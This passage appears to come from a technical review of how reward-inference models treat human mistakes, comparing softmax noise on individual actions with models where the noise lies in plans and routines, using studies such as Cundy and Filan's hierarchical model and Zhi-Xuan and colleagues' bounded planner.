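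Ghosal and colleagues then ran a study with seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons between pairs of routes for each of five known rewards. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations difficult by running six time steps a second and making movement slippery. For each reward, they fitted β on the other four. This improved the rewards they inferred from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), where people made few mistakes. The benefit was clearest when the observer could choose which kind of feedback to ask for (p = 0.0001). Each person contributed five trials, and the error bars treat all 35 trials as independent. If the significance tests did the same, they probably overstate the evidence.

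*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for handling people's mistakes, including those of Evans and colleagues and of Laidlaw and Dragan, assume that a person's policy stays fixed over time. A technician who is still learning a long procedure doesn't fit that assumption. Her effective β rises with practice, so an observer who fits one β to all her attempts will give her early mistakes too much weight as evidence of what she wants.

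*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that if one reward close to the true one explains the person's behaviour in every environment, the inferred reward works in new environments about as well as the person's own behaviour does. Compounding errors can break this condition too, because no single value for a prize can explain equal success rates in a short corridor and a long one.

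No task in Ghosal and colleagues' human study lasted more than 25 steps, so the study doesn't show whether a β fitted on short tasks works on long ones. Researchers could test this with the study's calibration method by giving people known rewards for routes of 10, 50 and 250 steps, keeping the steps equally difficult, and fitting β separately at each length. If β rises with length, the per-step model is overcounting people's choices, and the size of the rise would show how much to correct the rewards inferred from long demonstrations.

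## Do models with noise in plans fit people better than models with noise in single actions?

Models with noise in plans probably fit people better, but the evidence is limited. In a few studies, models in which people plan imperfectly or choose noisily among routines predicted human behaviour somewhat better than softmax over single actions. However, several of the most striking results come from simulated people built to match the winning model, and none of the studies measured how often people finish long narrow tasks.

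### A hundred actions in five routines

A technician who has run the same 100-action procedure for years may make only five decisions, such as to weigh out the reagents or set up the apparatus, and perform 20 actions after each one without further thought. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of research on machines that learn such routines, describes a similar process in which the machine picks an option and makes its next high-level decision only when that option ends.

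Suppose a person has four options at each choice, one of them right, with βR = 5. Under optimal values, a model with five choices gives her a 90% chance of making them all correctly and finishing, compared with 14% for a model with 100 choices. Under self-consistent values, her chance is 88% with five choices and effectively zero with 100.

These figures assume that she never makes an error while carrying out a routine. If she does, the errors still multiply over all 100 actions:

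| Chance of error per action within a routine | Finishes 100 actions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 82% |
| 1% | 33% |
| 2% | 12% |

She does slightly worse in the last row than with no routines, because she makes the usual errors in her actions and can also choose the wrong routine. So grouping actions helps only if practice makes her much more reliable within a routine than when choosing one. Softmax makes this fairly easy to achieve, since raising βR from 5 to 8 within a routine cuts her error rate from 2% to 0.1%.

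The number of wrong routines matters too. If she also had 150 useless routines to choose from each time, she would choose correctly only 49% of the time and finish 3% of the time. To finish 90% of the time again, she would need a βR of about 8.9. A modeller who adds routines to explain people's reliability can therefore predict that they are less reliable.

Even with routines, her success rate falls as tasks get longer, unless the routines get longer too. With 20 actions per routine, a 1,000-action task requires 50 choices, and she finishes it 37% of the time. The fall is still exponential, but its rate is a twentieth of what it would be without routines.

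### When the observer can't see the routines

Cundy and Filan built this idea into a full model of how people plan. The person has a set of options, each with a rule for acting, a set of states where she can start it and a probability of stopping in each state she reaches. Ordinary actions are included as options that end after one step. She chooses among the options by softmax on self-consistent values, with rationality parameter β. She then carries out the chosen option either without error or by another softmax, with a larger parameter βₒ, to represent a well-practiced skill.

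The observer sees only her states and actions, so he doesn't know where one option ended and the next began. He has to add up the probabilities of all the ways to divide the record into options.

Suppose a driver moves three cells north and arrives at her workplace. At each cell, she has a 50% chance of choosing the routine "drive to work" and a 30% chance of choosing the single action "north". She could have started the routine at the first, second or third cell, or not used it at all. These possibilities have probabilities of 0.5, 0.15, 0.045 and 0.027, which add up to 0.72. An observer can therefore be 96% sure that she used the routine, and shouldn't treat her three moves as three separate pieces of evidence about what she likes.

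A record of 100 actions can be divided into consecutive stretches in up to 2⁹⁹ ways, or about 6 × 10²⁹. Cundy and Filan's procedure lists the possible divisions, and they warn that the number grows exponentially. But in their model each choice depends only on the current state, so an observer can instead calculate the total probability of reaching each point in the record from the totals for earlier points. This means checking at most 5,050 stretches for each option. The harder problem is that the observer has to know which options are available.

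### A taxi driver with imperfect shortcuts

Cundy and Filan tested the model on a simulated taxi driver in a five-by-five grid. She picks up a passenger at one of four landmarks and drops them at another. Each move carries a penalty of 1, except that up to five cells have no penalty for entering, perhaps because they have little traffic. The observer has to work out which cells have no penalty.

The driver's routines are useful but not ideal. For instance, she may know the way to her workplace, which is next to one of the landmarks, so she drives there first and then to the landmark. An observer who assumes that she chooses every move separately can explain the detour by supposing that the cells along it are free.

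From up to five trips, the observer model that included her routines kept assigning high probability to the true reward function. The ordinary softmax observer put more and more probability on wrong reward functions as trips were added. This is the same mistake as in the example of the commuter who takes a slow route out of habit.

In a harder version, the observer didn't know her routines. He considered sets of up to three routines, each leading to one of 16 cells near the landmarks. After five trips, he gave the true reward function a probability of 0.55, while the ordinary observer gave it less than 0.03.

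The simulation shows that the ordinary model can fail badly when people use routines, but it doesn't test whether they do. Cundy and Filan generated the trips from the hierarchical model, which gave that model a large advantage. They also told the observer roughly where the routines led by leaving out the nine cells in the middle of the grid.

### Finding a way through Wikipedia

The second test used real people playing Wikispeedia, an online game in which a player starts at one Wikipedia article and tries to reach another by clicking as few links as possible. An observer who sees the first few clicks has to guess the target.

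Cundy and Filan gave each player a reward of 20 for reaching the target and a penalty of 1 for each click that didn't reach it. They assumed that players know how to reach certain popular pages, such as *United States* or *Europe*, and can choose to head for one of them as a single decision. The model fitted best with about 150 such pages, a β of 0.4 for choosing among options and a βₒ of 3 for carrying them out. These values imply that players choose where to go next quite haphazardly but are good at getting there.

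To measure accuracy, they compared the true target with a random page equally far from the player's current page, so guessing would be right half the time. Adding the popular pages raised average accuracy from 62% to 66%. That was about as good as an earlier method by Robert West and Jure Leskovec that compares the text of the articles, but worse than their best hand-designed method.

The hierarchical model was only slightly better at identifying what players were aiming for, but much better at predicting their clicks. On the games used for fitting, including the popular pages halved the negative log probability of the players' paths. For example, if the ordinary model gave a typical path a probability of 1 in 10,000, the hierarchical model would give it about 1 in 100.

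Some of it may also have nothing to do with routines. The hierarchical model used the training games to learn which pages players visit most, and the ordinary model had no such information. A fairer comparison would give the ordinary model a preference for popular pages too, then test whether treating a journey to one of them as a single choice still helped.

The data also leave out many of the mistakes that matter here. Cundy and Filan excluded every game in which the player used the back button, because the right action would then depend on where the player had been. They ignored pages with no outgoing links and dropped paths of more than 20 steps, which were less than 0.3% of the games. A player who clicks "back" has often just noticed a mistake, and reaching a page with no links is the closest thing in the game to a fatal mistake. The result is therefore modest evidence about how people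 choose between links and almost none about how often they fail.

### Planning a little, then acting

Several actions might depend on a single choice because a person is following a routine she already knows, or a new plan she is working out as she goes. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models someone who plans only part of the way to her goal, follows that plan and then plans again.

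When she needs a plan, she starts by drawing a random search budget, which is the number of possible future states she will consider before she stops. The settings in the main tests give an average of 38 states. She then searches outwards from where she is. She is more likely to examine a state if f, the distance to it plus a rough guess at the remaining distance, is low. The probability that she examines it next is proportional to exp(−f/γ), where γ is the amount of noise in the search (not a discount factor here).

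This softmax governs which states she examines while planning, rather than which actions she takes. When her search reaches the goal or runs out of budget, she adopts the path to the last state she examined. She follows that path and searches again only when it ends or something unexpected happens.

A person with a small planning budget can easily make a mistake she can't undo. In the maze puzzle where each key opens only one door, she roughly estimates the distance to a gem without accounting for the doors. She may use her only key on the first door along the direct route, and realise too late that there is a second door behind it. With a larger budget, she would have seen that she needed to collect more keys first.

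Her chance of finishing then depends much less on the number of steps. In a long corridor with no misleading turns, her rough guess is always right, so she hardly ever fails. If a 1,000-step task has three places where she fails unless she looks far enough ahead, and she does so 90% of the time at each, she finishes 73% of the time. She would finish a 50-step task with the same three places just as often.

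### A slip or a bad plan?

The planner model also helps an observer tell different mistakes apart. Suppose a person walks away from the gem she wants. On the long straight line with βc = 1, a softmax person steps the wrong way 12% of the time, but the probability of six wrong steps in a row is about 3 in a million. After six such steps, an observer who allows only for noisy actions would conclude that she wants something else.

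When a person walks six steps in the wrong direction, a bad plan explains the walk thousands of times better than six separate slips do, even if she has only a 5% chance of making such a plan. A single wrong step is more likely to be a slip. An observer whose model includes both kinds of mistake can therefore use the length and direction of a detour to infer which kind she made.

In the version by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the person always takes the action she planned. Alanqary and colleagues later added a small chance, at every step, that she does something else. They also let her get the goal slightly wrong for a while, like someone who means to spell "fiery" but has "firey" in mind.

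The observer infers goals from this model with an algorithm called *Sequential Inverse Plan Search*. He starts with several guesses about the person's goal and imagines a partial plan for each. After every action she takes, he gives more weight to the guesses that predicted it. If a plan runs out, he runs the planner again to extend it. This avoids solving the whole task for every possible goal, which the usual softmax method requires.

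### How well does it infer goals?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their method with Bayesian IRL, which assumes people choose each action by softmax. They used four simulated tasks: driving a taxi, collecting gems from a maze, spelling words with lettered blocks and attacking computer networks.

The network task has about 10³⁰ states, too many to calculate the value of every action. One version of Bayesian IRL sampled states at random and did no better than guessing in both the network task and the maze. This result is weak evidence about where people's noise comes from, because the method didn't compute the softmax model properly.

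A second version had all the test records in advance and concentrated its calculations on the states in them. No real observer could do this, but it makes the test of the noise assumption fairer. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first when given half and three-quarters of a record.

| Task | Planner model, at half | Softmax with advance records, at half | Planner model, at three-quarters | Softmax with advance records, at three-quarters |
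|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3 goals) | 56% | 44% | 67% | 86% |
| Maze with keys (3 goals) | 74% | 60% | 74% | 80% |
| Lettered blocks (5 goals) | 84% | 80% | 91% | 96% |
| Network attacks (20 goals) | 87% | 100% | 87% | 100% |

The planner model was ahead at the halfway point in three of the four tasks, but softmax was ahead in all four by the three-quarter point. This happened even though the planner model had generated the imperfect records, using the same settings that the planner method assumed.

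The planner method usually gave the true goal a much higher probability than softmax did. Halfway through the network records, the averages were 0.87 for the planner method and 0.24 for softmax. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attribute this to placing the randomness in planning, so that a few actions can reveal a whole plan.

But they also set β to 1 for the softmax person, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a discount factor of 0.9. Even one step from the goal, this person would choose the right action over one that wastes two moves only 55% of the time. An observer who expects such careless behaviour can't learn much from any one action, but can still rank the goals correctly. That is probably why the softmax model ranked the true network goal first every time but gave it a low probability. Fitting β might have removed much of the difference in confidence.

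The planner method also worked on people. Five volunteers each produced 30 records. Three-quarters of the way through a record, the method ranked the volunteer's true goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% with the blocks, compared with 33% and 20% for guessing. Its accuracy on simulated planners was 73% in the maze and 87% with the blocks, so people's goals were about as easy to infer in the maze but harder with the blocks. The results don't include a softmax observer for the same volunteers, so they show that the planner model is usable on people but not that it is better than a softmax model.

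### What observers make of mistakes

In a pilot study, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested whether the planner model matches how people interpret one another. Eight people watched ten recorded journeys through the maze and guessed the traveller's goal as each one unfolded. Their average guesses correlated at 0.89 with the planner model's estimates and at 0.51 with the softmax model's.

Alanqary and colleagues then ran two larger experiments. In the first, they recruited 20 people and analysed the answers of 18, after excluding those who failed comprehension checks or scored too low. Each participant watched 16 journeys through the maze. Some journeys were perfect, and others contained a few wrong steps, a short-sighted plan that the traveller later corrected, or a plan that put the gem permanently out of reach. In the second experiment, which used the lettered blocks, they recruited 32 people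 and analysed the answers of 27. Each participant watched ten of 16 sequences, some of which included a misspelling.

In the maze experiment, the full model, which included mistaken plans and actions, had a correlation of 0.87 with people's judgements. In the blocks experiment, where it also included mistaken goals, the correlation was 0.86. In both experiments, the full model did better overall than softmax and versions that left out one of these kinds of mistake.

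For example, one traveller wants the red gem, which is behind two doors, but uses up a key on the first door without collecting the others she needs. People recognised at that moment that she wanted the red gem, although she could no longer get it. The softmax model instead assigned less probability to the red gem and more to the yellow one, which she could still reach without a key. Similarly, when someone spelled "paer", people inferred that the intended word was "pear". The softmax model favoured "reap" because "paer" can be turned into "reap" in fewer moves.

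Softmax did slightly better than the full model on the maze journeys that contained only mistaken actions, as did a version that allowed for slips but not for bad plans. With the blocks, some of the simpler models slightly outperformed the full one on mistaken plans and mistaken actions. Softmax also matched people closely there when plans were short-sighted. Alanqary and colleagues suggest that this was because the bad plans took only one or two actions to undo, so an observer could easily mistake them for slips. Noise in single actions seems to account well enough only for mistakes that are over quickly.

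These experiments test how people judge mistakes rather than how they make them. The researchers designed some journeys to look like bad plans and others to look like slips. People might share an intuitive theory that others plan badly, but they might be wrong about how often or why this happens. The participants also weren't especially good at explaining what they saw. They noticed 81% of the mistakes in the maze and 70% of those with the blocks, but correctly identified mistaken actions only 20% of the time.

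### Predicting what people do themselves

People's own choices would be better evidence. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, start from a weakness of softmax that is unrelated to task length. The chance of an error depends only on how much worse the wrong action is, not on how hard the right one is to find. Suppose a person prefers an orange star to a blue one. The orange star is equally far away in two mazes, but in one the route is much harder to work out, so she settles for the blue star there. Softmax predicts the same choice in both mazes.

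The model by Jacob and colleagues gives each person a typical amount of computation and infers it along with what the person wants. In a simulated maze, it predicted 44% of the next moves, compared with 20% for softmax, but the simulated people were built to follow the model. Jacob and colleagues also applied it to human data, including chess games and 46,994 rounds of a game in which one player describes a colour so that another can pick it out. They report that the model matched or outperformed softmax across the three tasks. The inferred amount of computation was also related to the players' skill, which suggests that it measures something real about them.

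*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gains in predicting people's own actions. In one computer task, 52 people crossed a road on foot, and in another, 47 people overtook cars on a motorway. The standard method assumes a person adds up all her future rewards before each softmax choice. The new method trains several policies on the same reward. Each policy counts rewards directly for only a limited number of steps and uses a rough estimate for the rest. The method then learns which mixture of these policies best predicts people's actions in each situation.

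Limiting the model's foresight raised the share of actions it predicted correctly from 55% to 65% for pedestrians and from 63% to 72% for drivers, on road layouts and traffic scenarios not used in training. This is good evidence that people don't plan as far ahead as the standard model assumes, at least when they have to react quickly.

It is much weaker evidence for noise in plans. Both models still draw a new random action at every step, which is five times a second in the driving task. Jacob and colleagues' model also draws a new amount of computation at each step. A person with little foresight will make the same mistake whenever she returns to the same situation, so her errors are less random than under ordinary softmax. But neither model lets her commit to a plan, and the remaining noise would still compound over a long, narrow task.

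### One β for the plan and another for carrying it out

A modeller can combine plans and actions by giving each its own β. The person first chooses a plan by softmax with one parameter, and then chooses the actions that carry it out with another. The probability of her record is the sum over all the plans she might have had:

P(record | goal) = Σ P(plan | goal) × P(record | plan)

If the model assigns an infinite loss to any action that makes the plan impossible, the person never takes such an action at any execution β above zero. As β approaches zero, all the other actions become equally likely. Someone moving a cup to a shelf might then wave it about at random on the way, but she would never drop it.

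This is often a sensible description of skilled movement, since we can infer very little about what a person wants from the exact path of their hand. In the corridor, only one action at each step keeps the plan possible, so she would carry out any plan without error. If she chose her plan from four with βR = 5, she would succeed 98% of the time, however long the corridor was.

But if she does drop the cup, the model gives her record a probability of zero under every plan that required her to hold it, so the observer would have to conclude that she meant to drop it. To allow for accidents, the modeller has to make the loss finite, and then errors accumulate over the steps again.

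A modeller can tell which version is right by comparing success rates at different task lengths, but not from flawless records. Suppose people choose from the same number of plans for a 10-action task and a 100-action task. If they finish 98% of both, nearly all of their failures come from choosing a bad plan. If they finish 97% of the short task and 89% of the long one, they also make an error on about 0.1% of actions. None of the studies of plans and routines described here compared people's success rates in this way.

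### What the extra structure costs

When the noise is in plans, the observer has to infer which routines the person has, which one she is following and how reliably she follows it, as well as the reward. In the taxi task, a routine without randomness assigns one of six actions to each of 500 states, so there are 6⁵⁰⁰, or about 10³⁸⁹, possible routines. (Cundy and Filan reverse the two numbers and write 500⁶, which is far smaller.) A person could have any combination of them. Cundy and Filan kept the problem manageable by allowing at most three routines from a short list, and they say that their method wouldn't scale to the 150 routines they used for Wikispeedia.

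Planner models can take less computing than softmax models, even though they have extra hidden variables. In the small taxi task, Sequential Inverse Plan Search took about 2.6 seconds per step, 16 times as long as the version of Bayesian IRL that sampled states at random. But in the maze it took 0.9 seconds and the softmax method took 154, because the softmax method tried to find the exact value of every action in about 100,000 states, while the planner considered only a few thousand.

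It may be harder to guess how people plan, and a wrong guess can reduce accuracy, though it doesn't always. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested their method on simulated people who judged distance differently than the observer assumed. In the blocks task, accuracy fell from 87% to 43%, partly because these simulated people behaved more erratically, which would make them hard to read under any model. In the maze, the simulated people used a better rule than the observer assumed, and accuracy rose from 73% to 90%.

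One way to avoid guessing is to record the routines directly. *SPLASH!* (2025) trains machines for a long game of capture the flag and has people demonstrate their strategy by choosing from routines that the designers wrote in advance. Learning from these choices reproduced a demonstrator's overall strategy with less data than learning from every small action. The method suits games that people can play by picking from a menu, but it wouldn't help with a video of a laboratory technician, and it can't reveal a routine that the designers left out.

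A modeller can also attribute too much behaviour to routine. If an observer assumes that the commuter chose the slow route once, at the start, and has followed it as a routine since, he learns nothing about her preferences from any day after the first. That is right if she stopped thinking about the route, but if she reconsiders each morning and keeps choosing it because she enjoys it, he will never learn that she does.
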